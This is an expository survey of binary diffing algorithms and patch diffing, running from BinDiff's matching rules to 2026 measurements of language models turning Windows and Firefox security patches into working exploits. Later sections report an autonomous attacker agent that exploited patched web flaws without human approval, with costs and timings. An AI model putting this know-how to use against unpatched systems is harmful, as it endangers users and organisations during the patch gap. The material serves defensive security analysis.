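The tool now examines their neighbours. `main` calls two functions with equal triples, so the tool can't yet match them. `parse` has one caller and one callee in each version, so `load` matches `load` and `trim` matches `trim`. `save` is then the only unmatched function that `main` calls, so it matches too. Flake's first version followed calls only from caller to callee, so it would have stopped after `main`, `parse` and `trim`.

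From `save` the tool reaches `pack`, whose triple has changed. If the tool matches only functions with equal triples, `pack` stays unmatched in both versions, and the analyst finds it on the list of functions without a counterpart. The nearest-triple rule pairs the two versions of `pack` because no other candidate remains, and comparing their blocks then shows the new `if`. That rule is risky when there are more candidates. Applied to the whole program at the start, it would have paired the old `pack` with the new `trim`, which has the same triple.

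### Blocks and instructions

Once two functions match, Dullien and Rolles pair their basic blocks by the same procedure, with a different triple. It consists of the shortest distance from the block to the function's exit, the shortest distance from the entry to the block, and the number of calls in the block. If distance means the number of arrows, the four blocks of `store_name` have these triples:

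```
block 1   (2, 0, 1)     measures the name
block 2   (1, 1, 1)     copies it
block 3   (1, 1, 0)     reports that it is too long
block 4   (0, 2, 0)     returns
```

All four triples differ, so every block would find its partner at once. Blocks 2 and 3 differ only because block 2 calls `strcpy`.

The tool uses two distances because a small edit usually affects one region of a function. A block above the edit keeps its distance from the entry, and a block below it keeps its distance to the exit. Each block's other distance may change, and an inserted block can shift it for a large part of the function. When the tool moves from a matched pair of blocks to their neighbours, it therefore calculates the difference δ between the pair's two triples and allows for the same difference in the next comparison. Within a matched pair, it matches instructions by their distance from the block's beginning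 and end, and by the texts and functions they refer to.

### The small primes product

Reordered instructions would still make two equivalent blocks look different. Dullien and Rolles solved this by assigning a small odd prime number τ(m) to each mnemonic m, which is the name of an instruction type, such as `mov` or `call`. They then multiply the primes of all n instructions in a block:

P = τ(m₁) · τ(m₂) · … · τ(mₙ) mod 2⁶⁴.

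Reordering the instructions in a block does not change its product P. Because every whole number has only one factorization into primes, two blocks with the same P must contain the same number of each type of instruction, as long as the products stay below 2⁶⁴.

Let `mov` be 3, `push` 5, `sub` 7, `call` 11, `cmp` 13 and `ja` 17. A compiler could arrange the first block of `store_name` in either of these ways:

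```
old build                       new build
push  rbp          5            push  rbp          5
push  rbx          5            mov   rbp, rdi     3
sub   rsp, 8       7            push  rbx          5
mov   rbp, rdi     3            mov   rbx, rsi     3
mov   rbx, rsi     3            sub   rsp, 8       7
mov   rdi, rsi     3            mov   rdi, rsi     3
call  strlen      11            call  strlen      11
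cmp   rax, 31     13            cmp   rax, 31     13
ja    too_long    17            ja    too_long    17
```

Both columns give 3³ · 5² · 7 · 11 · 13 · 17 = 11,486,475. Different registers would give the same result, because the product depends only on the mnemonics. An inverted branch would change the product. If `jbe` has the prime 19, replacing `ja` with `jbe` gives 12,837,825, and the tool has to match the block in some other way.

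The product is taken modulo 2⁶⁴ for speed, since a processor can multiply 64-bit numbers directly and discard the overflow. With 100 types of instruction, the largest prime is 547, so the product for a block of up to seven instructions never overflows. In longer blocks, two different sets of instructions could leave the same remainder by chance. Dullien and Rolles considered the method safe for blocks of up to 13 instructions and very probably for much longer ones.

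### The first tests

Flake tried the 2004 version on two Windows libraries. It matched 1,522 of about 2,300 functions in three minutes between versions of `wininet.dll` from two successive service packs of Windows XP. It matched 100 of about 130 between versions of `msgsvc.dll` from before and after a security update. Link-time optimization had broken the functions into scattered fragments, which made them hard to match by signature. A quarter to a third of the functions still had no match, and Flake named small functions as the main difficulty.

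A year later, Dullien and Rolles tested the extended method on two variants of the malware Bagle. They had named every function in Bagle.W and added comments throughout, but had not yet annotated Bagle.X. Their program matched all but six very small functions of Bagle.X, and only three of the matched functions had changed significantly, which left an analyst nine functions to read. The program also carried over all but 10 of the 1,524 comments in the matched functions. The run took less than 30 seconds.

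The conditions favoured the method, because Bagle.W and Bagle.X were closely related and their author had probably built both with the same compiler and settings. Dullien and Rolles relied on the call graph staying largely the same across compilers and processors, but they acknowledged that some modern compilers alter it by inlining even complex functions. *Match & Mend* (2025), a system for repairing vulnerable programs, matches code using a version of BinDiff's algorithm from the analysis toolkit angr. This works well in most cases, but matching is still difficult when one build has inlined functions or unrolled loops and the other has not.

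### How BinDiff orders its rules

BinDiff became a commercial product of Dullien's company zynamics, which later joined Google, and its source code became public with version 8. The program has accumulated many matching rules over the years. zynamics' *BinDiff Manual* ranks them by the quality of the matches they produce:

| What has to agree | Match quality |
|---|---|
| The function's raw bytes | very good |
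| Its real name | very good |
| The shapes of both functions joined by a call | very good |
| The function's shape (MD index) | good |
| Its instructions, in any order (primes product) | good |
| Local shape only (relaxed MD index) | medium |
| The texts it refers to | medium |
| Its place in address order, among functions of equal shape | poor |
| Its number of loops | poor |
| The position of the call to it, in a matched caller | very poor |

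BinDiff starts by applying a strong rule to the whole program. If only one function in each version has a given value under that rule, BinDiff matches the two. If several functions share the value, BinDiff tries the next rule on that group alone, and continues down the list until it finds unique pairs or runs out of rules. It then repeats this among the callers and callees of each new pair, matches the pair's basic blocks, and matches functions that corresponding blocks call. It applies the next rule to the rest of the program only after these steps. The weak rules are therefore applied to few functions, mostly ones that already have something in common. For example, pairing functions by the order of their addresses makes little sense for a whole program, but it can be a reasonable guess for three identical functions in a row.

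The MD index in the table condenses the shape of a graph into one number, based on how many arrows enter and leave the nodes and on each node's level. In `store_name`, block 1 is on the top level, blocks 2 and 3 are on the next, and block 4 is at the bottom. BinDiff can also count the levels upwards from the exit. The relaxed MD index ignores levels, so it tolerates more change but distinguishes fewer functions. BinDiff calculates the index for control-flow graphs, where it describes a function's internal shape, and for call graphs, where it describes the function's position in the program. The MD index distinguishes far more functions than the triple does, because many graphs with different shapes have the same number of blocks and arrows.

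### Similarity and confidence

BinDiff gives each matched pair two scores between 0 and 1. Confidence depends on which rules produced the match. It is an average of their quality ratings, which BinDiff passes through an S-shaped curve so that a few weak matches do not ruin the score of an otherwise well-matched function. Similarity describes how much of the function stayed the same, with approximately these weights:

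similarity = confidence × (0.25e + 0.15b + 0.10i + 0.50m).

Here e, b and i are the proportions of arrows, blocks and instructions that BinDiff matched, and m measures how close the two MD indices are. For the whole program, BinDiff uses a similar sum but leaves out library functions, because two unrelated programs that contain the same runtime library would otherwise appear similar.

The similarity and confidence scores measure different things. A function that BinDiff matched by name may have high confidence and low similarity, because it is certainly the same function but the vendor has rewritten it. Two short functions that BinDiff paired only by their order may be identical in form but unrelated. zynamics states that such a pair can have high similarity and low confidence, although its formula should rule this out. The formula multiplies by the confidence, so a low confidence always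 gives a low similarity. An analyst sorts the list by similarity to find the changes, and should check the confidence before trusting a pair.

### What the shape of a program leaves out

Flake tested the 2004 method on many programs and never found it reporting a change in an unchanged function. But it missed changes in constants, buffer sizes and signedness, which determines whether a number can be negative. Flake acknowledged that Sabin's comparison of instructions would catch a changed constant or buffer size. He accepted this limitation because security updates that changed only constants seemed to be very rare, and he planned to add buffer sizes to the comparison.

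BinDiff now compares mnemonics as well as shapes, so it detects some of these changes. If `store_name` treated the length as a signed number, the compiler would write `jg` instead of `ja`, and BinDiff would flag a changed instruction. But it still ignores operands, the values and registers that an instruction works on, so it would miss a limit of 63 instead of 31. The manual lists a marker for changed operands with the note "not yet implemented".

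Diaphora, a free tool that Joxean Koret has developed since 2015, can also compare the output of IDA's decompiler, where the new limit would appear as a change from `uVar1 < 32` to `uVar1 < 64`. Because Diaphora combines many rules, some for graphs and some for text, papers describe it differently. *Binary Diff Summarization using Large Language Models* (2025) classes it as graph-based, while Zhu, Tang and colleagues, in *BINALIGNER* (2026), describe it as a comparison of strings that works poorly when different compiler settings alter the decompiled code. Cohen, David and colleagues, in *QBinDiff* (2024), say that Diaphora has good precision but poor recall, meaning that the matches it reports are usually right but it misses too many.

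### Functions left without a partner

BinDiff's original procedure could miss matches even between identical programs. *BinSlayer* (Bourquin, King and Robbins, 2013) gives an example that compares a tiny program with itself, using only the triples. Nine functions match in the first step and seven more through their neighbours, but three remain unmatched. Two of these have the same triple, so the rule cannot distinguish them. The third would match if the tool repeated the first step on the remaining functions.

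A more serious problem is that a modified function may no longer have the same triple as its earlier version. Bourquin and colleagues wanted to measure how similar two malware samples are, so they needed to match such functions as well. BinSlayer runs BinDiff's algorithm first and then assigns partners to the remaining functions all at once. Pairing a function with triple (α, β, γ) and one with triple (α′, β′, γ′) costs

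|α − α′| + |β − β′| + |γ − γ′|,

and declaring a function deleted or new costs the sum of its three numbers. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assigning workers to tasks, finds the combination with the lowest total cost.

With these costs, BinSlayer pairs too many functions. Suppose a vendor removed a function with the triple (3, 3, 0) and added an unrelated one with (4, 5, 2). Pairing them costs 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, while one deletion and one insertion cost 6 + 11 = 17. The difference between two positive numbers is always smaller than their sum, so pairing always costs less. Bourquin and colleagues therefore added a validator, which compares the blocks of each proposed pair. If too few blocks match, it doubles the cost of that pair and runs the assignment again.

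Bourquin and colleagues tested BinSlayer on eight command-line programs from the GNU coreutils collection, comparing versions 6.10 and 8.15 with 8.19. BinSlayer found more correct matches than BinDiff's algorithm alone, especially between the versions further apart. It also introduced wrong matches, and the validator removed only some of them. They published the results as bar charts without exact figures, and they compared BinSlayer with their own implementation of BinDiff, which used only a few of the rules. It is therefore uncertain how much BinSlayer would improve on the real BinDiff.

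### The best match for the whole program

Both BinDiff and BinSlayer keep the matches they make early on, even if a different choice would have suited the rest of the program better. Mengin and Rossi (2021), in *Binary Diffing as a Network Alignment Problem via Belief Propagation*, identified another weakness of spreading outwards from fixed points, which is that a function can find a partner only near functions that already match. Their tool QBinDiff, developed at the security company Quarkslab, scores complete sets of matches instead. With its default costs, it looks for the set that maximizes

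α · (sum of the similarities of all matched pairs) + (1 − α) · (number of preserved calls),

where each function may have at most one partner. This α is a weight between 0 and 1, normally 0.75. A call counts as preserved if the caller's partner also calls the callee's partner.

In the six-function program above, the correct matching preserves all five calls. If the similarities depended only on the triples, swapping the partners of `load` and `save` would leave them unchanged. But the matching would then preserve only three calls, losing those from `load` to `parse` and from `save` to `pack`, and the score would drop by 0.25 · 2 = 0.5. QBinDiff can therefore reject the swap without having matched `parse` first.

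No known method finds the best set of pairs quickly in every case, so QBinDiff uses an approximation called belief propagation. It estimates whether each possible pair belongs in the set, then repeatedly updates each estimate using messages from the pairs that support or rule out that pair, until the estimates settle. To save time, the user can discard unlikely pairs at the start.

Mengin and Rossi compared every pair among dozens of versions of three libraries, all built with the same compiler and settings. Precision is the percentage of reported matches that are correct, and recall is the percentage of true matches that the tool found.

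| Library | Average functions | BinDiff: precision, recall | QBinDiff: precision, recall | Time: BinDiff, QBinDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | 153 | 94.3%, 97.5% | 95.5%, 99.5% | 1 s, 3 s |
| Libsodium | 589 | 75.2%, 86.9% | 72.2%, 88.0% | 1 s, 20 s |
| OpenSSL | 3,473 | 57.2%, 68.1% | 60.5%, 78.3% | 4 s, 302 s |

QBinDiff's clearest gain is in recall on OpenSSL, but it took about 75 times as long there. The tools performed about equally on neighbouring versions, and the gap widened as versions grew further apart. Precision was low partly because Mengin and Rossi made QBinDiff match every function it could, even when the match was poor. Some errors are also debatable. Libsodium's developers had split several functions into a short wrapper that kept the old name and a new function that contained the old code. Mengin and Rossi counted the wrapper as the correct match.

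Mengin and Rossi also replaced QBinDiff's simple similarity measure, which mostly counts instructions, blocks and calls, with learned embeddings, but this did not improve the results. The choice of matching method mattered more than the choice of similarity measure in almost all cases.

QBinDiff also lets the analyst set certain matches in advance. Gardiner (2026), in *S12X Patch Diffing with QBinDiff*, used this on the brake controller of a heavy truck, where BinDiff had paired the code for one serial port with the code for another. Gardiner forced QBinDiff to match all the interrupt handlers, the functions that respond to signals from the hardware, because the processor's table identifies them. In one of three controllers, QBinDiff then classed 1,100 functions as unchanged, 12 as modified and 127 as deleted. Thirteen matches were doubtful, and Gardiner knew of no wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues,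 who maintain QBinDiff, still consider the standard tools good enough for ordinary comparisons, since QBinDiff needs more time, memory and expertise.

### Blocks that split and merge

All of these tools pair one block with one block. That works poorly if the two versions come from different compilers or run on different processors. Zhu and colleagues show an OpenSSL function in which two blocks of the unoptimized build correspond to a single block of the optimized one, so a one-to-one match leaves one of the unoptimized blocks unmatched.

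The tool BinAligner matches groups of blocks. It starts from blocks where paths divide, join, begin or end, and pairs a block in one function with a block in the other if they have the same number of incoming arrows and the same number of outgoing arrows. From each pair it follows the arrows in both functions and adds any simple chains of blocks, so a chain of three blocks can match a single block. It then adds nearby branching blocks even if they have no exact counterpart, because a compiler may have moved code from one branch to another. Finally, a small neural network compares the two groups by features that exist on every processor, such as the numbers of instructions, calls and constants.

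Zhu and colleagues measured the results by F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). When they compared programs for ordinary PC processors with the same programs for ARM, BinAligner scored between 0.96 and 0.99, while the best competing tool stayed below 0.5. The advantage nearly disappeared when only the compiler differed; on coreutils, BinAligner scored 0.883 and the best competitor 0.888. In a harder test, they trained the tools on unoptimized code and then compared programs for the two processors that a newer compiler had fully optimized. BinAligner's score dropped to 0.79, and the next best tool scored 0.29.

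Zhu and colleagues compared BinAligner with other tools based on machine learning, some of which they had adapted for the comparison. They did not test BinDiff, so the figures do not show how much BinAligner would improve on it. BinAligner also does a narrower job than BinDiff, aligning the code inside two functions that the user has already paired. In a stripped program, an analyst would still need a tool such as BinDiff or QBinDiff to find those pairs.

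## Patch diffing and the time it takes to understand a security fix, 2004 to 2026

A security update contains the fix, so anyone with the old and new versions of a program can compare them to find it. Analysts call this patch diffing. Defenders use it to judge how urgent an update is and whether it removes the flaw completely. Attackers use it to find the flaw, which they can still exploit on machines that haven't been updated. Security researchers call such a flaw an N-day, while a zero-day is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about.

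Vendors often publish few details about the flaws they fix, to give customers time to update. How much time customers get depends on how quickly someone can work out the details from the patch.

### From a list of changes to the fix

The analyst first gets both versions of the updated file. This is easy for Windows, because Microsoft posts the patched files publicly, along with a short advisory for each flaw. The old version should be the last one before the update, since an earlier one would add unrelated changes. A tool such as BinDiff then matches the functions, and the analyst discards the identical ones and ranks the rest, usually by similarity. The analyst can narrow the search further using the advisory, for example by starting with the functions that handle fonts if the flaw involves font files.

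The tool can't tell which of the remaining changes is the fix. Suppose that an update adds one line to each of three functions, and that the analyst has already recognized the library function `strlen`:

```
FUN_00401136    if (31 < strlen(param_2)) return -1;
FUN_00402a70    if (param_1 == 0) return -1;
FUN_00405c18    if (DAT_0040e010 < 3) return 0;
```

The first function is `store_name`, which in this example had no length check before the update. A diffing tool finds a new comparison and a new exit from the function in all three places. To recognize the first as the security fix, the analyst has to notice that the function then copies the text into a space for 32 characters, and trace the calls back to find out whether an outsider can supply that text. The second check might only prevent a crash when a file is missing, and the third might turn off some log messages.

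Similarity scores aren't enough to identify the security fix either. A redesigned menu may change hundreds of blocks, while the fix may add one comparison to a long function and leave its score close to 1.

### Two Windows updates in 2004

Dullien and Rolles applied their matching program to two Microsoft updates from 2004. One was for the firewall product ISA Server. NISCC, a British government body that worked on critical infrastructure security, had announced flaws in several companies' software for H.323, a standard for voice and video calls. The flaws were in code that decoded ASN.1, a format for structured messages, but Microsoft would not say exactly what it had fixed.

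The program found 8 changed functions among the 1,655 in `H323ASN1.DLL`. Some of the changes added checks on numbers that determined how much data to decode. The others added a check that a value was below 129 before it was passed to a function in a separate library, `MSASN1.DLL`. Dullien and Rolles read that function and found that it used the value to calculate how much memory to reserve. A very large value made the calculation overflow and start again near zero, so the function reserved too little memory and then wrote past the end of it.

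Microsoft had added the check to the calling program and left the library function as it was, so every other program that called the function needed its own check. Dullien and Rolles searched the rest of the system and found that the Windows library for H.323 calls and the video-conferencing program NetMeeting both lacked one. Attackers could have exploited both flaws over a network, and Microsoft didn't fix them until a few months later. Comparing versions alone could not have found these flaws, because neither program had changed. The whole analysis took less than three hours, including less than five minutes to run the matching program.

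The second update was for `SCHANNEL.DLL`, the Windows library for encrypted connections. Microsoft stated in its bulletin that a flaw in the code for PCT, an obsolete protocol, could give an attacker full control of a server. More than 20 functions had changed, but only one, `Pct1SrvHandleUniHello`, had a name that suggested PCT. The old version of this function took a text, inverted the bits of every character and appended the result to the original. The new version made sure the combined text was at most 32 characters long.

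Dullien and Rolles understood this flaw in under 30 minutes and had a reliable exploit within 10 hours. They concluded that withholding details was unlikely to deter attackers, and that the common practice of waiting a week or two before installing an update was highly dangerous. They also warned that an incomplete fix could do more harm than good by drawing attention to the remaining flaws. The two cases show that a vendor could not count on having even a day, but they can't show how long a typical patch takes to analyze, especially because the analysts had written the tool themselves and one of the answers was in a function's name.

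### Comparing what the code does

Recompilation can make the list of changes much longer. To fix an overflow caused by long file names, the maintainers of the compression program gzip added five lines of code to one function. After recompilation, all 75 non-empty functions differed, mainly because the compiler had reordered their basic blocks. *BinHunt* (Gao, Reiter and Song, 2008) used this patch to test a tool that looks for semantic differences, meaning changes in what the code does. It called differences in the instructions alone syntactic.

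A structural comparison ignores the order of the blocks, but it retains other noise. It can also miss a real change, as this small example shows. Let x and y be the numbers that the registers hold at the start:

```
old version         add  rbx, rbx       result: 2x
harmless change     shl  r12, 1         result: 2x
real change         add  rbx, rax       result: x + y
```

The instruction `shl` moves a number's bits one place to the left, which doubles it. A tool that compares mnemonics would report the harmless change from `add` to `shl` but miss the real change, where the mnemonic is still `add`.

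BinHunt compares the results instead. It first translates the program from the roughly 300 instructions of the PC processors of the time into a simpler language with about a dozen kinds of statement. It then works through each basic block with symbols in place of numbers, a technique called symbolic execution, and writes every result as a formula. A theorem prover checks whether the formulas for two blocks agree for all inputs. BinHunt has no record of which register in one version corresponds to which in the other, so it tries every pairing. It gives equivalent blocks a score of 1.0 if they use the same registers and 0.9 if they use different ones. The harmless change above would get 0.9, and the real one would get less.

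Two blocks that the prover reports as different always behave differently. A finding that they are the same is less certain because the translation loses some detail, although Gao and colleagues knew of no case where this had hidden an important change. The guarantee also applies only to single blocks. A compiler can move work from one block to the next, which changes what both blocks do but not what the function does. Comparing entire functions would have avoided this problem, but it took too long even for functions of moderate size.

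Unlike BinDiff, BinHunt can also undo a match if another choice leads to a better result. It looks for the largest part two graphs share, trying the most similar blocks first and abandoning a line of search once that line can't beat the best result so far.

In the gzip test, BinHunt matched all 75 functions correctly. Several pairs scored below 0.8, but only one pair had a large difference (26) in the number of unmatched blocks between its two functions. That pair was a caller with more than 900 blocks. The compiler had inlined the function the maintainers edited into it, and BinHunt found the new blocks there. The analysis took about an hour.

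The second test used a fix in the archiving program tar for a flaw that let attackers overwrite files outside the intended folder. The maintainers had moved a test for a slash from the middle of a loop to its beginning. More than 95% of the 470 matched pairs of functions scored 1.0, and the function with the fix had the lowest score, 0.57. BinHunt could match only about two-thirds of the blocks in that function, so understanding the change took more effort than for gzip.

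Microsoft's ASP.NET, a system for running websites, was the easiest of the three. The old file had 38 non-empty functions, and the new one had 39, with the addition of `FlipSlashes`. The flaw was that ASP.NET had checked web addresses for forward slashes but not for backslashes.

Gao and colleagues chose patches that only fixed the flaw, and noted that new features would have made the search harder. A new feature is also a semantic change, so BinHunt would report it alongside the fix. Speed was another limitation. For gzip, BinHunt compared every old function with every new one, or 75 × 75 = 5,625 pairs. If all 1,655 functions of `H323ASN1.DLL` had changed in the same way, there would have been 2.7 million pairs, almost 500 times as many.

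In *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation Is Possible* (2008), Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues tried to automate the judgement as well, for one common kind of fix. Many patches add a check on the program's input, and an input that fails the new check may cause harm in the old version. Their system searched for such inputs and tested them. It produced exploits for five Microsoft programs from patches distributed through Windows Update. They acknowledged that the method would not always work, but argued that defenders should assume attackers could generate exploits this way.

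Gao and colleagues, one of whom had also worked on the exploit generator, suggested running BinHunt first, so that the generator would have to examine only the one real difference in gzip rather than changes in 75 functions. Even together, the two systems could handle only the kinds of fix their designers had anticipated. Someone still had to read the code to understand any other kind.

### Language models and 21 Windows patches

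Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic gave this work to language models in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. They chose 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft had disclosed in January and February 2026. All 21 let someone who could already run programs on a computer gain more rights on it. The models' training data ended before the disclosures, so it could not have covered the flaws.

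For each flaw, the model received what an attacker could have had on the day of the patch:

- the vulnerable and the patched binary
- Microsoft's public symbols, which supply the names of functions
- the decompiled code of the vulnerable version, produced with Ghidra
- a list of differences between functions, produced with the diffing tool Ghidriff
- Microsoft's advisory, which gives the type of flaw and its severity

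Conventional tools had already done the matching, which took about two hours for all the files together. The models had to decide which change was the fix and understand what had been wrong, as Dullien and Rolles had done by hand. The models could test their ideas on a computer running the vulnerable version of Windows.

The first test was whether a model could crash the vulnerable system by triggering the flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model at the time, did this for 18 of the 21 flaws. The first crash took 31 minutes and all 18 came within six hours, at a total cost of about $2,200. Three of Anthropic's other models, tested with their safeguards turned off, each succeeded on between 13 and 15 flaws. To verify the crashes, a grading system repeated each one on a fresh machine, and a language model looked for cheating and for crashes unrelated to the assigned flaw.

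The second test was whether a model could go on to gain full control of the system. Mythos Preview produced eight distinct exploits that did this, at a total cost of $15,700, or about $2,000 each. No other model succeeded, although Claude Opus 4.8 came close in several attempts. The gap between models was therefore much wider for complete exploits than for crashes. In most cases, understanding the patch was no longer the obstacle for the weaker models.

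Microsoft's forecasts poorly predicted what Mythos Preview could do. In its advisories, Microsoft rated exploitation as "less likely" or "unlikely" for 14 of the 21 flaws. The model caused a crash with 13 of these and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

Some conditions favoured the models, which had function names and were counted as solving a flaw if any of three attempts succeeded. Xiao and colleagues had no human analysts work on the same patches, so the study doesn't measure how much faster the models were than a person. For comparison they cited older cases in which weeks passed between a patch and an attack, but those delays included time when nobody was working on an exploit. Dullien and Rolles needed only ten hours in 2004, although the `SCHANNEL.DLL` flaw was of a simple kind and Windows has since gained many protections that make such errors harder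 to exploit. Speed has changed less since then than who can do the work and how many patches they can handle at once.

### With the source code available

Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on 18 patches for SpiderMonkey, the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. Firefox is open source, so the models could read the changed lines of source code. They also received the two compiled versions, the component's name and the severity rating, but not the advisory or the test that Mozilla, Firefox's developer, had written for the fix. The table compares the results for Mythos Preview. The time for the last Windows exploit comes from Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*.

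| | Windows kernel | Firefox |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 21 | 18 |
| Changes shown in source code | no | yes |
| Flaws that the model used to cause a crash | 18 | 14 |
| Time to first crash | 31 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Time to last crash | under 6 hours | about 3 hours |
| Complete exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time to last exploit | about 5.7 hours | about 12 hours |

The model got started sooner with source code but succeeded on a smaller share of the patches. That smaller share doesn't show that source code is no help, because the programs and types of flaw were different, and in the Windows test the model had the advisory. But the results suggest that shipping a program only in compiled form now protects a fix much less than it once did, at least when function names are public.

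The Firefox tests also measured reliability by giving each model 50 attempts at each of the 18 patches. Mythos Preview caused the right crash on all 50 attempts for 7 patches, while Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6 each did so for only one. The tests used the JavaScript engine by itself, and an attack on a complete browser usually has to overcome further defences.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested the browser itself a few months later. They used GLM 5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. The model compromised six recent Firefox releases, working from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, with about $1,000 of computing. Opening a web page could have exposed a user's files and saved passwords. No one can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded, whereas Anthropic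 can restrict access to Mythos Preview.

### An attackers' tool

By then, attackers were using language models in the same way. The November edition of Google's quarterly report on how criminals and governments use AI, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), describes a shift from simple prompts to systems of agents that work on their own. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, describes one such system, exploit_agent, which Google found on a server that its operator had left exposed. Whenever a vendor announced a patch for a popular web application, exploit_agent compared the code before and after, looked for the flaw, wrote an exploit and ran the exploit without human approval.

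Google had reported no fully autonomous attacks of this kind in the previous edition, two months earlier. Kelli Vanderlee, a co-author of the report, told Information Age (*Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, 2026) that this was the first case Google had identified in which an attacker had automated the whole sequence, from finding a flaw to breaking into organizations. The attacker was mainly interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The server held stolen data but also tools for guessing passwords, so some of the data may have come from other attacks.

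Web application code is often available as readable source, so its versions are easier to compare than those of a Windows binary. The case is therefore strong evidence that attackers have automated work from patches, but weaker evidence that they have automated binary diffing. Riley also reports that, according to Google, attackers might prefer N-days to zero-days because a patch limits how much code a model has to examine.

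### Closing the patch gap

The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its installation. Attackers have long exploited this gap, but often slowly. Xiao and colleagues cite the WannaCry attack of 2017, which came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and a 2023 flaw in Citrix's network products, for which a public exploit took about two weeks. In a 2020 analysis of 25 N-days by the security company Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

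Attackers can study a fix to open-source software before users can install it. Mozilla's fixes appear first in its public source repository, and for the 18 patches in the study, the median wait until a release was 19 days. Mythos Preview produced its first exploit in just under an hour, so an attacker with the same model could have had that exploit 18 days before the corrected version of Firefox came out. Mozilla has since begun releasing small updates roughly weekly instead of monthly.

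Microsoft publishes the fix and the update together, so for Windows the delay comes from installing it. Even Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for organizations, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a customer's devices, and it doesn't force a restart until day 11. Mythos Preview finished all eight of its Windows exploits in under six hours. An attacker needs more time to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but these steps don't depend on a rare skill the way reverse engineering did.

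Organizations can't always install every patch immediately. Axios reports that administrators often test a patch first in case it makes systems crash, and that many patches require downtime. Medical devices and industrial control systems may have fixed maintenance dates or depend on the manufacturer for updates. Vendors can help by offering patches that need no restart, as Microsoft already does for some critical flaws. Xiao and colleagues consider reducing the number of flaws a more durable solution, for instance by rewriting important components in languages such as Rust that prevent many memory errors. Administrators also need to know which systems still contain the old code, and telling a patched copy from a vulnerable one is a difficult matching problem.

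Recent break-ins suggest that known flaws deserve this attention. According to Google's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*, attackers got in through third-party software in 44.5% of the cases Google observed among its cloud customers in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half. They mostly used flaws that were already public. Google's data covers only part of the activity on its cloud, so the size of the jump may not be typical.

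### Hundreds of fixes in one update

AI also helps vendors find flaws, and their updates have grown as a result. Schneier (2026), in *Microsoft's Patching*, reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed a record 570 flaws in July 2026, about 620 in August and about 972 in September, 112 of them critical. Schneier sees this as an example of AI helping defenders more than attackers, and expects the numbers to keep rising until there are no flaws left that the models can find, but agrees with Microsoft that the time available to install a patch has shrunk to nothing.

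A large update may make each fix harder to find among the others. BinHunt becomes slower as the number of semantic differences grows, and in the `SCHANNEL.DLL` case, an analyst without function names would have had more than 20 candidates to read. However, the 972 fixes are spread over many products and files, and the advisories indicate where to look. Mythos Preview found 18 of 21 assigned flaws in ordinary Windows updates, whatever else had changed in the same files. Those updates were from January and February, before the record months, so a much more crowded file might still slow a model down.

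Hiding one fix among many would protect only that fix. An attacker who doesn't care which flaw to use can examine the changes in any order and stop at the first useful one, and a larger update gives them more to choose from. Mythos Preview's crashes in the Windows test cost about $100 per patch. At that rate, 972 patches would cost roughly $100,000. This estimate is rough, because many of the 972 would be harder to test than a kernel flaw and others would be of no use to an attacker. A well-funded group could still afford it, and one that picked the most promising advisories would spend far less.

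Vendors that have to write so many fixes may leave more of them incomplete. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved, and they often corrected only some of the vulnerable paths through the code. Results from six difficult flaws are weak evidence about routine fixes, and a vendor's engineers would normally review a patch before releasing it. But if a partial fix is released, anyone who compares the two versions can learn about the flaw and look for the paths that are still vulnerable, as Dullien and Rolles did with `H323ASN1.DLL`.

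## Function-similarity search, from hashes to learned embeddings

When a flaw in a library becomes public, the vulnerable function may also be in hundreds of other products whose makers copied the library. To find those copies, function-similarity search ranks every function in a large collection of programs by its similarity to the vulnerable one, even if the two were compiled with different compilers, at different optimization levels or for different processors. In *A Large Scale Study of AI-based Binary Function Similarity Detection Techniques*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched 3.7 million functions from the firmware of 58 devices.

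Exact signatures can be used to search a collection of that size quickly, but they miss a function that has been rebuilt differently. Diffing tools such as BinDiff tolerate more change, but they are designed to compare two versions of one program, where each matched function helps to match its neighbours. A vulnerable function copied into an unrelated program may have entirely different neighbours.

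Comparing the query with millions of functions graph by graph would also take too long. Search tools therefore reduce each function to a short hash or a list of numbers in advance, and compare only these when a query arrives.

### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

One way to describe a function is as a set of small features, such as pairs of consecutive instructions. The Jaccard similarity of two sets is the number of features they share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them:

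J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

Suppose a piece of code consists of `push`, `mov`, `call`, `cmp` and `ja`, and a rebuilt version ends in `jbe` because the compiler has inverted the branch. Each version has four pairs of adjacent instructions. They share three of the five different pairs found across both versions, so their similarity is 0.6.

MinHash, which Andrei Broder published in 1997 for comparing documents, estimates this number from short signatures. It uses several hash functions, each of which assigns every possible feature a fixed but random-looking number. For each hash function, the signature keeps only the smallest number among the features in the set:

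```
                        hash 1   hash 2   hash 3   hash 4
push mov   (both)         7        2        9        5
mov call   (both)         3        8        6        4
call cmp   (both)         9        5        2        8
cmp ja     (old only)     1        6        7        3
cmp jbe    (new only)     4        7        5        1

old signature             1        2        2        3
new signature             3        2        2        1
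```

The signatures agree in two of four places, which gives an estimated Jaccard similarity of 0.5. Under each hash function, any of the five features is equally likely to have the smallest number. The signatures agree in the corresponding place if the feature with the smallest number is one of the three that both versions contain, so the probability of agreement is 3/5, the true Jaccard similarity. Using more hash functions makes the estimate more accurate.

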